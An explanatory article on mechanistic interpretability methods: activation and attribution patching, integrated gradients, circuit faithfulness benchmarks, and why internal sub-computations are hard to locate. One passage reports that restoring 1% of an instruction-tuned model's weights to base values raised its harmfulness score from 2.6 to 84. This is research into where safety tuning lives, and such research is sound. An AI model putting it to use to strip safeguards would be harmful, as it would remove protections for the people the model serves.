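# Finding the intermediate sub-computations of a neural network when their correct outputs are unknown

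## How attribution traces a known output back into a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. A network may reach an answer in steps. Asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city, it might compute the state first and then the capital. Computing the state would be a sub-computation, a step whose result later steps use but the output does not include. Unlike that result, the final answer is visible to everyone. Researchers can trace it back into the network with attribution methods, which give each internal part a score for how much it contributed to the answer.

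Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then modifies. The numbers computed during a run are the network's activations, while its weights stay fixed after training. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a large set of simple units called neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks add their results to the list at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more probable as the next token.

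A component is any part that a method can single out, such as a head, an MLP block or a neuron. The network's computational graph has these components as nodes, with an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that the field usually studies. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is claimed to carry out a given computation. Heads and neurons are convenient units more than natural ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things.

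### Patching one activation at a time

Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". A competent model completes them with "Paris" and "Rome". The prompts match in everything but the country, so any difference between the two runs comes from the country too. Attribution also needs a target, the single number whose change it will explain. A natural one here is the logit difference

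m = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome).

Suppose m is +4 on the French prompt and −4 on the Italian one (all numbers in this example are invented). Activation patching, in the form that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out, then goes like this:

1. Run the network on the French prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Italian prompt and note m, here −4.
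3. Run the Italian prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one chosen component with the saved French value. Everything downstream of that component runs as normal.
4. Read m again. If it has gone from −4 to +2, the patch has covered 6 of the 8 points that separate the prompts, and the component carries much of the information about the country.
5. Repeat for every other component.

The metric is the difference between two logits rather than the probability of "Paris" because parts of the network that promote city names in general raise both logits, so their effect cancels. Probability also grows exponentially with the logit. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, this exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere.

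The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying French activations into the Italian run tests whether a component is sufficient to bring "Paris" back, while copying Italian activations into the French run tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give different results for the same component. If a component C needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore C's output, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone is enough to disrupt it. If C needs only one of the two inputs, restoring A alone is enough, and breaking A alone has no effect.

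Real networks have this kind of redundancy, which also complicates ablation. Ablating a component means removing its contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another prompt. In one well-studied circuit, backup heads become active when researchers ablate the heads that normally do the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the ablated component looked less than a third as important as it was.

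### The gradient shortcut

Patching requires one run of the network per component, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of components. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues call this growth prohibitive for the largest models. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda proposed estimating all the effects at once.

Hold the Italian prompt fixed and treat m as a function of one component's activation h, itself a list of numbers. The gradient ∂m/∂h records, for each number in the list, how fast m changes when that number changes slightly. Write h′ for the same component's activation on the French prompt. The first-order Taylor approximation is

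m(h′) ≈ m(h) + (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h,

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". Subtract m(h) from both sides:

effect of replacing h by h′ ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h.

This method, called attribution patching, takes little compute because a single backward pass yields ∂m/∂h for every activation in the network. Backpropagation starts from m and moves towards the input one layer at a time, computing each layer's gradient from the gradient of the layer above. Two forward runs give the values of h and h′, and each component then requires only a subtraction and a dot product. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward runs, a speed-up of 30,000 times.

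With two heads whose activations have only two entries each, the sum looks like this:

| Component | h (Italy) | h′ (France) | ∂m/∂h | Estimated effect on m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (2, 0.5) | 2 × 2 + (−1) × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Head B | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (0.1, 5) | 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 5 = 0.1 |

Patching head A should raise m from −4 to about −0.5. Patching head B should have almost no effect. Its second entry has the steepest gradient in the table, but that entry is 2 on both prompts, and the formula gives zero for any step whose value is the same on both.

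The same method can be applied to edges by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this edge version beat the automated methods of the time, which ran the patches instead of estimating their effects.

### Where the straight line fails

The approximation assumes that m keeps changing at the rate it has at the starting point. Suppose instead that m = 4 × min(h, 1), so that raising h beyond 1 has no effect, and that h is 3 while h′ is 0. The true effect of the replacement is −4, but the gradient at h = 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. This problem is called saturation, and it makes an important component disappear from the ranking.

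Integrated gradients, a technique that originally served to score the inputs of a network, replaces the gradient at the starting point with its average along the straight line from h to h′:

effect = (h′ − h) · average of ∂m/∂h at h + α(h′ − h), for α from 0 to 1.

In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 4 for the last third. The average is 4/3, and 4/3 × (−3) gives the correct answer of −4. In practice, the average is estimated from a few points. Using five points, at h = 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, gives an average of 1.6 and an estimate of −4.8, which is off by a fifth but much closer than zero.

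Following this line separately for every component would lose much of the speed. Hanna and colleagues therefore blend the two prompts at the input, run the network on five such blends, and average each edge's gradient over the five runs, handling all edges at once. The result is no longer exact for a single component, even with infinitely many blends, but on six tasks in GPT-2 small their circuits reproduced the network's behaviour at least as well as those from the plain shortcut. The gradient can still be close to zero along much of a straight path. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found this in the first and last fifth of the path for one edge. It lets the path bend to follow the gradient, and reports gains in faithfulness of up to 17.7%.

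Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the shortcut's errors against true patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components in each, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Errors were largest, at 42% to 69%, on factual recall, the type of task most like the Paris example. However, the corrupted prompts in those tasks contained a random token, a cruder change than swapping France for Italy. In one GPT-2 circuit, the head ranked 7th by true patching was ranked 27th by the shortcut.

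Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the non-linear response of the network downstream of the patched component. Integrated gradients with ten steps per head cut the error from 18% to 3% in one GPT-2 task, but only from 69% to 64% for factual recall in the small model Pythia-410M. In a model with 8 billion weights, the method would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Zhang and Wang's remedy adds the next term of the Taylor series, which requires one more backward pass.

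The shortcut is still useful for drawing up a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it this way, then checking the candidates with true patching. The risk is then that a component that matters never reaches the shortlist. Zhang, Zheng and Wang, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), patch a small sample exactly and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the rest.

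### From scores to a circuit

A ranking of edges becomes a circuit once someone decides how many to keep. The test of the circuit is faithfulness: how closely it reproduces, on its own, what the whole network does. Let C be the circuit with everything outside it ablated, G the full network, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

In the running example, suppose we want to explain the French prompt and we ablate by inserting activations from the Italian run. The full network gives m(G) = 4. Ablating everything reproduces the Italian run, so m(∅) = −4. If the circuit alone gives 2.8, its faithfulness is (2.8 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.85, the level that Hanna and colleagues aimed for with 1–2% of the edges. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that omits them can score higher than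 the full network.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on equal terms. Its circuit track covers four tasks: completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (the IOI task, for indirect object identification), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. A method submits circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The benchmark's CMD score is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across those sizes, so 0 is perfect. Its CPR score is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. Some of the CMD scores:

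| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| True patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – |

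When the answer is known, gradient methods find small circuits that behave much like the whole network, and the version with blended inputs did best on average. Exact patching, in the bottom row, oddly did worse than the gradient methods that are supposed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was too slow to run on enough examples, and that an edge's individual score may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed at once. They also trained a model around a circuit they had chosen in advance. In that model, the best method ranked a true circuit edge above a false one about 81% of the time, while exact patching did so 28% of the time, which is worse than chance. Finding a circuit that behaves like the whole network is evidently no guarantee of finding the right edges.

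*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in a follow-up contest from averaging several methods and from discarding edges whose score changes sign between samples. The gains were uneven. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, the entry that discarded unstable edges did worse than the blended-input method, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the current leading method, learns to rank components by gradient descent instead of assessing them one at a time. Each training step draws a random budget k and turns the components' scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with weight 0.3 outputs 30% of its activation on the original prompt plus 70% of its activation on the other prompt. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer under every budget,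 which produces a single ranking with smaller circuits nested inside larger ones. After one training step, the expected scores match a form of integrated gradients. With further training, each component's score also depends on the others'.

Arora and colleagues report first place on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. They also acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit, and that a random ordering scores about 0.25 because faithfulness must rise to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole network. A circuit that matched the network at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 is therefore good evidence that the method finds components that push the output towards the right answer, but does little to show that its circuits behave like the network. On a stricter measure, which rewards small circuits that still rank the right answer above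 the alternative, the method beat integrated gradients for some types of component and was slightly behind for others.

The target can be a score other than a logit, even one with no gradient. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues had a judge model rate how helpfully Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to harmful requests, and used reinforcement learning to rank the weight changes between this model and its untuned base version. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base values raised the harmfulness score from 2.6 to 84, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81% to 79.5%.

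## Why an internal step gives attribution nothing to start from

Logit differences and harmfulness ratings both measure the network's output. An internal step has no output of its own, so there is no such number to trace back from. Nobody has written down the step's correct result either, but this lack of labels is the smaller part of the problem.

### Missing labels and missing outputs

Suppose nobody knows the right answer to a prompt. Attribution can go ahead anyway, because it explains what the network outputs, whether or not that is true. The target can be the logit of whichever token the network ranks first. Another option is to compare the whole output distribution before and after a patch, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

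KL = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) ).

Here p(t) is the probability of token t in the normal run, q(t) is its probability in the patched run, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a good metric for comparing full outputs rather than studying one task.

Syed and colleagues point out that the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is also zero. Plain attribution patching from that point therefore gives every component a score of zero. Integrated gradients can avoid this because most of its path lies away from the minimum.

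*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) scores components without the second prompt. The method averages the gradient of the task's loss over several paraphrases of each example, then looks for directions that the gradients of many examples share. Components that contribute strongly to those directions get high scores. In GPT-2 small, the ten highest-scoring heads for the IOI task all belonged to the circuit that earlier work had found. But the loss depends on the model's output, so the method still needs a known task.

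Now consider the step itself. Let h be the activation at some layer and position, and let v be a list of numbers of the same length. Then

m = v · h

is a single number, and backpropagation can start from it exactly as it would from a logit. A logit has nearly this form already: apart from a rescaling step, it is the final residual stream multiplied by a fixed direction for that token. The network's last weight matrix contains one such direction for "Paris" and another for "Rome". No matrix lists the direction for "the state is Texas" halfway through the network. So what is missing is v, along with the layer and position at which to apply it.

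Heimersheim and Nanda suggest internal targets, such as the activation of a key neuron, a head's attention to a particular name, or the projection of an activation onto a probe (a classifier trained to read a variable from activations). Each works once somebody has found the right neuron, head or probe.

Trying every possibility is infeasible. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 entries at each position, which gives 2⁷⁶⁸ possible subsets of entries. There are also infinitely many directions that mix entries, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of such searches. A single direction may not be enough, since the survey cites evidence that language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions.

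A wrong guess would not be obvious either, because attribution ranks components for any v, including a random one, and the ranking doesn't show whether v carries the result of a step.

### Two algorithms with the same output

Take a network that receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs a² − b². (*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) uses a network trained on this formula as a test case.) The network could square first or factor first. With a = 5 and b = 3:

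| | Square first | Factor first |
|---|---|---|
| First step | a² = 25, b² = 9 | a + b = 8, a − b = 2 |
| Second step | 25 − 9 = 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |

The outputs agree, and so do the gradients with respect to the inputs. If the network squares first, the output changes at the rate 2a = 10 as a increases and −2b = −6 as b increases. If it factors first, increasing a raises both factors, so the product changes at the rate 2 + 8 = 10. Increasing b raises one factor and lowers the other, which gives 2 − 8 = −6. More data wouldn't distinguish them, because the two formulas are the same function and have the same output and derivatives at every input.

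To tell them apart, someone has to change an intermediate value and leave the rest of the calculation alone. Run the network on a = 6 and b = 4, where the answer is 20, and copy one intermediate value from that run into the first:

- Replacing a² gives 36 − 9 = 27.
- Replacing a + b gives 10 × 2 = 20.

This works on paper because the table shows where a² and a + b are. In a real network nobody knows where they are, and a patch in the wrong place can produce the same numbers. If the patch overwrites a itself before any arithmetic, both algorithms output 27, since (6 + 3)(6 − 3) is also 27. If it overwrites the finished answer, both output 20. So 27 is evidence of squaring only if the patch did not overwrite a, and 20 is evidence of factoring only if the patch overwrote the sum rather than the answer. Even then, other ways of matching the formula to the network may also pass the test.

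Instead of guessing v, one can trace a circuit from the final answer and try to read the steps off it. This relies on high scores to pick out the components that carry out each step that matters to the answer. Those components often don't have high scores, and even when they do, the scores don't show what the step is.

### Steps that are the same in both runs

Suppose the network factors first. The runs (5, 3) and (6, 4) then have one intermediate value in common, because a − b is 2 in both. Attribution patching scores the two first-step values as follows:

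- a + b: (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h = (10 − 8) × 2 = 4.
- a − b: (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h = (2 − 2) × 8 = 0.

The sum gets credit for the whole difference between 16 and 20, and the subtraction gets none, although the answer depends on both and is more sensitive to the subtraction. Exact patching would also give the subtraction zero, since it would overwrite a 2 with a 2, so the zero is not an approximation error. Integrated gradients gives zero too, because it multiplies its average gradient by the same h′ − h.

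Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It can't find a component that registers "this is a political leader" or "the answer is a country", because that component's activation is the same on both prompts. Nanda makes the same point about the IOI task, where swapping the names does not reveal how the model computes that the next word should be a name.

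A different pair of runs can give a step a score, but the researcher needs to know roughly what the step is to design a prompt that changes it and keeps the others fixed. In the subtraction example, using the run (6, 3), where a − b = 3, would give the subtraction a score. For IOI, Heimersheim and Nanda list several changes to the prompt that each expose something different. Replacing a name shows where the model represents names. Reversing the order in which two names first appear, without changing who gives and who receives, separates a name from its position.

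Zero ablation needs no second prompt and can detect a step that never varies. But it is less precise than patching, because ablating a component harms the output if the component matters for any reason, including that the prompt is in English. It also tends to push activations further from their normal range than patching does.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Even a high score doesn't distinguish a step from the steps after it. In the factoring network, replacing a + b raises the output from 16 to 20, an effect of 4. Replacing the product 8 × 2 with 20 also has an effect of 4. If three more components merely copied the product forward, each would score 4 too.

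This follows from the chain rule. Let one component hold s, let the next compute t from s alone, and let the output m depend on s only through t. To a first approximation, a change Δs produces the change Δt = (dt/ds) · Δs. The score of t is then

Δt · (dm/dt) = Δs · (dt/ds) · (dm/dt) = Δs · (dm/ds),

which is the score of s. The score passes along the chain unchanged, whatever each link computes. When several chains meet, their contributions add up. Nothing in the total marks the point at which a sub-computation finished.

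In Nanda's analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, one prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Patching shows that information about the second "John" stays at that word until about layers 7 and 8, then moves to the end of the prompt. This finding alone fits two algorithms. The network might detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and send that information forward, or it might send the name itself forward and check for the repeat at the end. Other experiments on this circuit support the first algorithm.

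Path patching is a finer technique that replaces a component's activation only in the input to one chosen later component. A researcher can use it to check whether A affects C directly or through B. This shows in more detail how the components are connected, but the researcher still has to interpret what B computes. Sharkey and colleagues similarly complain that automated circuit discovery in general finds the relevant subgraph but leaves people to describe its parts.

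Circuit methods usually average a component's score over all the examples of a task, which can make the steps even harder to separate. If a network squared first on some inputs and factored first on others, averaging would produce one circuit containing both sets of components. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) says this practice assumes, without testing, that each task has a single mechanism.

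### Backup components and interactions

A backup component can completely hide a step from attribution. Suppose the factoring network has one for its sum. The main component outputs s, normally 8, and the backup outputs the difference (a + b) − s, normally 0. The multiplication uses the total of the two outputs. If s is replaced with 10, the backup outputs −2, so the total stays at 8 and the answer stays at 16. The main component therefore gets an attribution score of zero, even though it computes the sum.

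*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats backups as one case of a more general problem, which is that a component's effect can depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Between the runs (5, 3) and (6, 3), the sum goes from 8 to 9 and the difference from 2 to 3. Changing the sum from 8 to 9 adds 2 to the answer if the difference is 2, but 3 if the difference is 3. Patching the sum therefore measures an effect of 2 in the first run and 3 in the second, and this gap of 1 is the interaction.

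In general, the interaction is the product of three things: how much the component changes between the runs, how much the rest of the network changes, and how strongly the effect of one depends on the other. In the example, the product is 1 × 1 × 1. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the two effects add. In the squaring network the effects always add, because raising a² from 25 to 36 adds 11 whatever b² is.

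Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much interactions matter by ranking attention heads twice on each task, once for each direction of patching. The two rankings should match if interactions are negligible. On subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On IOI with the names swapped, it was 0.919. With prompts that differed more, it fell to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

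Choosing a pair of prompts is hard when the step is unknown. If the prompts are very similar, the interactions stay small, but most steps don't change between the runs and so score zero. Using very different prompts changes more steps, but makes the scores depend heavily on the direction of the patch.

Switching to the direction that avoids the interaction term doesn't solve the problem. On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this direction gives near-zero scores to the heads that perform an internal step, detecting a repeated name, because those heads matter only when other heads are also active.

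They also warn about test networks built by Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. These networks are appealing for testing methods of finding steps because their steps are known in advance. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, however, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair, so a method could do well on these and still fail on a trained network.

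*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tries to build interactions into the search. It starts from a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so a test that only removes her throw finds that it made no difference. The solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then breaks only if Suzy throws.

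The equivalent for a network is to patch a component and pin others downstream at their normal values, so that they can't compensate. In the example above, pinning the backup at 0 gives a total of 10 and an answer of 20, which restores the full effect of 4. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, the heads that normally copy the right name to the output scored 0.14 when patched without pinning, while their backups scored 0.74. With pinning, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

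Nobody knows in advance which components to pin, and testing every combination would take far too long. The method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose, JuntaLearner, therefore learns which sets of heads are worth testing:

1. Give every head a trainable score, and draw several random sets of k heads, with high-scoring heads more likely to be drawn.
2. Patch all the heads of a set at once, and pin a chosen fraction of the heads downstream.
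3. Measure how far the logit difference falls, and adjust the scores to favour sets that make it fall further.
4. Repeat, reducing k in stages.

A large set can include a head together with its backups, so their joint effect shows up. The smaller sets that follow help separate the heads that matter from the others.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on 15 combinations of model and task. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched ("kill"), and how much of that remains after subtracting the average damage to other tasks ("net"). All three averages give extra weight to small circuits, and higher is better:

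| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The method clearly beats the gradient shortcut, but its lead over exact patching of one head at a time is tiny, which is surprising if interactions distort single-head scores as badly as the IOI example suggests. Choosing the best settings for each task and measure widened the lead, to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but those settings were chosen using the same scores being compared. Pinning helped less than the IOI example would suggest. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and on Qwen3-1.7B it improved net but lowered the other two. Starting with large sets and shrinking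 them improved all three scores on every model. On the largest model, the method was also faster, with training taking about 15 minutes and exact patching 97.

JuntaLearner may therefore reduce the chance that a backup hides an important head. But it still measures every effect in the logits of the final answer, so it needs a known output, as the older methods do.

### Steps that nobody has named

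A network could also reach 16 without computing a² or a + b, by adding the odd numbers from 2b + 1 to 2a − 1, which here are 7 and 9. This sum always equals a² − b², but a researcher who had thought only of squaring and factoring would have no reason to look for the 7.

Sharkey and colleagues cite a real case like this, a small transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. People would add the numbers and subtract the modulus if necessary. The network instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

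Mueller and colleagues describe a similar case in their survey. Researchers expected a network trained on the board game Othello to represent which squares held black pieces and which held white. Later work found that this guess was close but had the wrong variable. The network represented whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its representation of the same piece switched every turn.

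### What can replace the missing target

Mueller and colleagues distinguish two ways to search when there are too many candidates to test one by one. In a supervised search, the researcher supplies task-specific information, such as labels for a suspected variable or a diagram of the algorithm the network might be using. In an unsupervised search, the method looks for structure in the network's activations, gradients or weights without such information.

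A supervised search can confirm or reject a particular guess, but according to Mueller and colleagues, it doesn't show what to guess or how a rejected guess was wrong. It can also confirm a wrong guess. A probe might recover a² from a network that factors first, simply because the activations contain a.

An unsupervised search could find the 7 in 7 + 9, but it returns a large collection of unlabeled candidates, many of which may play no part in the task. Researchers then have to work out what the candidates represent and use interventions to check that the network relies on them. They also have no correct answers to score the collection against, so they use proxies, such as how well the candidates reconstruct the original activations.

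Both kinds of search need something to take the place of the missing output. Researchers have tried at least seven substitutes. The first four in this table require a guess about the step, and the last three do not:

| Substitute for the target | How it would work for a² − b² | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a separate question | Ask the network for a + b alone, and trace that answer back | The step, and a way to ask for it |
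| Labels for a guessed variable | Calculate a + b for every input, and look for components whose outputs group by its value | The variable |
| The predicted result of a swap | Replace the suspected a + b, and check that the output is 20 | The whole algorithm |
| A word for the middle answer | Look for the token "8" in the layers before "16" appears | The likely middle answer |
| Features found without labels | Trace "16" back through them, and see whether one responds to sums of 8 | The final output, and an interpretation of the features |
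| Similarities between examples | Group the inputs by the components that they use | A varied set of inputs, and an interpretation of the groups |
| Pieces of the weights | Split the weights so that each input needs only a few pieces | An interpretation of the pieces |

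## Turning the step into a task of its own

The most direct substitute for the missing target is to ask the network for the step alone, such as a + b, and trace that answer back through the network. The researcher still has to show that the network uses the same circuit when it computes a² − b².

A network trained only on the larger task usually can't perform the step as a separate task, because nothing in its training connected the step to the output. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) switched off weights until the remaining network could perform it. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) instead trained a network on simple operations as well as combinations of them, so it could already perform the simple ones separately. Both teams searched for circuits using continuous sparsification.

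### Training a mask

Give every weight a switch m, which is 1 if the weight stays and 0 if it goes. The full set of switches is called a mask. Training leaves the weights themselves unchanged and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

loss on the step's own task + λ · (number of switches that are on).

The second term favours small circuits, and λ sets how strongly.

A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Continuous sparsification therefore replaces m with σ(βs), where s is a trainable number and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When β is 1, s = 0.05 gives 0.51, so the switch is about half on and training can easily push it either way. Training gradually raises β, which reaches 200 in Lepori and colleagues' experiments. At that point, s = 0.05 gives 0.99995 and s = −0.05 gives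 0.00005, so rounding to 1 or 0 changes almost nothing.

Mondorf and colleagues put the switches on neuron activations instead of weights. A neuron that is switched off outputs its average value for that operation. They also train each circuit to match the full network's output probabilities rather than the correct answers.

### A subnetwork for each half of a rule

In each vision task in Lepori and colleagues' study, a network is given four images and has to pick the odd one out. In one task, three of the images contain two shapes, one inside the other and touching it. The fourth image lacks the nesting, the contact, or both. The suspected steps are a check for "inside" and a check for "contact". Two other tasks each pair one of these checks with a check on the number of shapes. In the language tasks, the steps are working out whether each of two words in a sentence is singular or plural.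 The two words are either a subject and its verb or a pronoun and the noun it refers to.

The networks first learned the full rule, almost always to above 99% accuracy. To find the "inside" check, Lepori and colleagues then trained a mask on a version of the task in which only nesting decides which image is odd. For the test they returned to the original rule, using odd images that fail exactly one check. If the network has a separate part for each check, the results should look like this:

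| | Odd image isn't nested | Odd image doesn't touch |
|---|---|---|
| "Inside" subnetwork alone | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
| Network without it | Low accuracy | High accuracy |

If the network has only memorised what a correct image looks like as a whole, the two columns should be about equal.

The subnetworks did what the top row predicts for every step. The bottom row held up less well. These are the numbers of steps for which the gap between the columns was statistically significant at the 5% level:

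| Network | Subnetwork alone | Network without it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Wide ResNet50 (images) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| BERT-Small (text) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A vision transformer dropped out of the study because it never learned the tasks well enough.

On the task that combines contact and number, removing the contact subnetwork from ResNet50 mainly harmed the contact check, but removing the number subnetwork had no significant selective effect. Lepori and colleagues suggest that contact has a small module of its own, while number is more spread out. The weight counts don't fit this explanation well, because in two of the three networks the contact masks kept 6 to 8 million weights and the number masks kept fewer than 0.7 million.

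Pretraining on general text made the separation more consistent in BERT-Small. It made no clear difference to ResNet50, but ResNet50 was pretrained only on images from the same tasks, so the two cases aren't directly comparable.

### Did the mask find the step or create it?

Training a mask can produce a solution that the network never used. To test for this, Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights. This still produced subnetworks that performed one check and not the other. For ResNet50, these subnetworks did not differ significantly from those in trained networks on any of the six steps. Finding a subnetwork that can perform a step is therefore weak evidence that the original network performs it.

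Ablation is more informative. Removing the subnetworks from a random ResNet50 left accuracy at chance in both columns. In a random BERT-Small, removing them often reduced accuracy more on the check that should have been unaffected than on the other. The trained networks differed significantly from the random ones on three of six steps in ResNet50 and on all four in BERT-Small.

However, an untrained ResNet50 probably performs the task poorly to begin with, so removing a subnetwork could hardly have shown selective damage. The comparison also favours the trained networks because the settings were chosen for them. For each step, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings and chose the one whose subnetwork, when removed, caused the most selective damage on validation examples. They reused those settings for the random networks instead of running a separate search.

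Even real selective damage could be the result of memorisation. A network might have memorised un-nested images and non-touching images as two kinds of wrong answer and stored them in different weights. Removing the weights for one kind would then spare the other, even though the network had no general check for either property.

Repeating the search can produce a different subnetwork, which is another reason for caution. In one ResNet50, three runs for the "inside" check found nearly the same subnetwork. In every layer, at least 96% of the weights that appeared in any of the three masks appeared in all of them. For the number check, the figure was between 13% and 52%, depending on the layer. Quite different sets of weights can evidently perform the number check, and the mask doesn't show which set the network uses.

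### Circuits for editing strings

Mondorf and colleagues studied a transformer with about 58 million weights, trained on ten string operations. Given A B C, for example, "copy" returns A B C, "echo" returns A B C C, "repeat" returns A B C A B C, and "reverse" returns C B A. "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. The other four operations join two strings or delete one of them.

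The circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the neuron activations. The smallest was for copy and the largest was for "prepend", which puts the second of two strings before the first. The circuits got between 73% and 99% of the answers to their own operations exactly right.

If the network repeats a string by copying it twice, the repeat circuit should be able to copy, and it should contain the copy circuit. The table shows both measures for the other single-string operations:

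| Circuit | Accuracy on copy | Share of the copy circuit that it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 42% |
| Echo | 83% | 56% |
| Swap | 65% | 54% |
| Shift | 16% | 55% |
| Reverse | 0% | 57% |

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the copy circuit is largely embedded in the others. But the repeat circuit contains the least of it despite being the best of them at copying, while the reverse circuit contains the most and can't copy at all. The overlap is well above chance, since a random set of neurons as large as the reverse circuit would include only about 16% of the copy circuit. Some neurons may be shared only because every operation needs them, for example to read the input.

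Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by switching on every neuron that belongs to either of them:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both combined | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The combined circuit can echo, which neither part could do on its own. Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of some modularity. But the combined circuit can barely reverse, although it contains the whole reverse circuit, and self-contained modules shouldn't interfere with each other this much. Combining swap with reverse had a similar effect. Accuracy on shift rose to 33%, from 7% and 0% for the separate circuits, while accuracy on reverse fell from 96% to 45%.

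Another possible explanation for the new skill is that combining two circuits restores more of the full network, which echoes almost perfectly. Adding as many randomly chosen neurons to the repeat circuit as the second circuit adds would help tell the two explanations apart.

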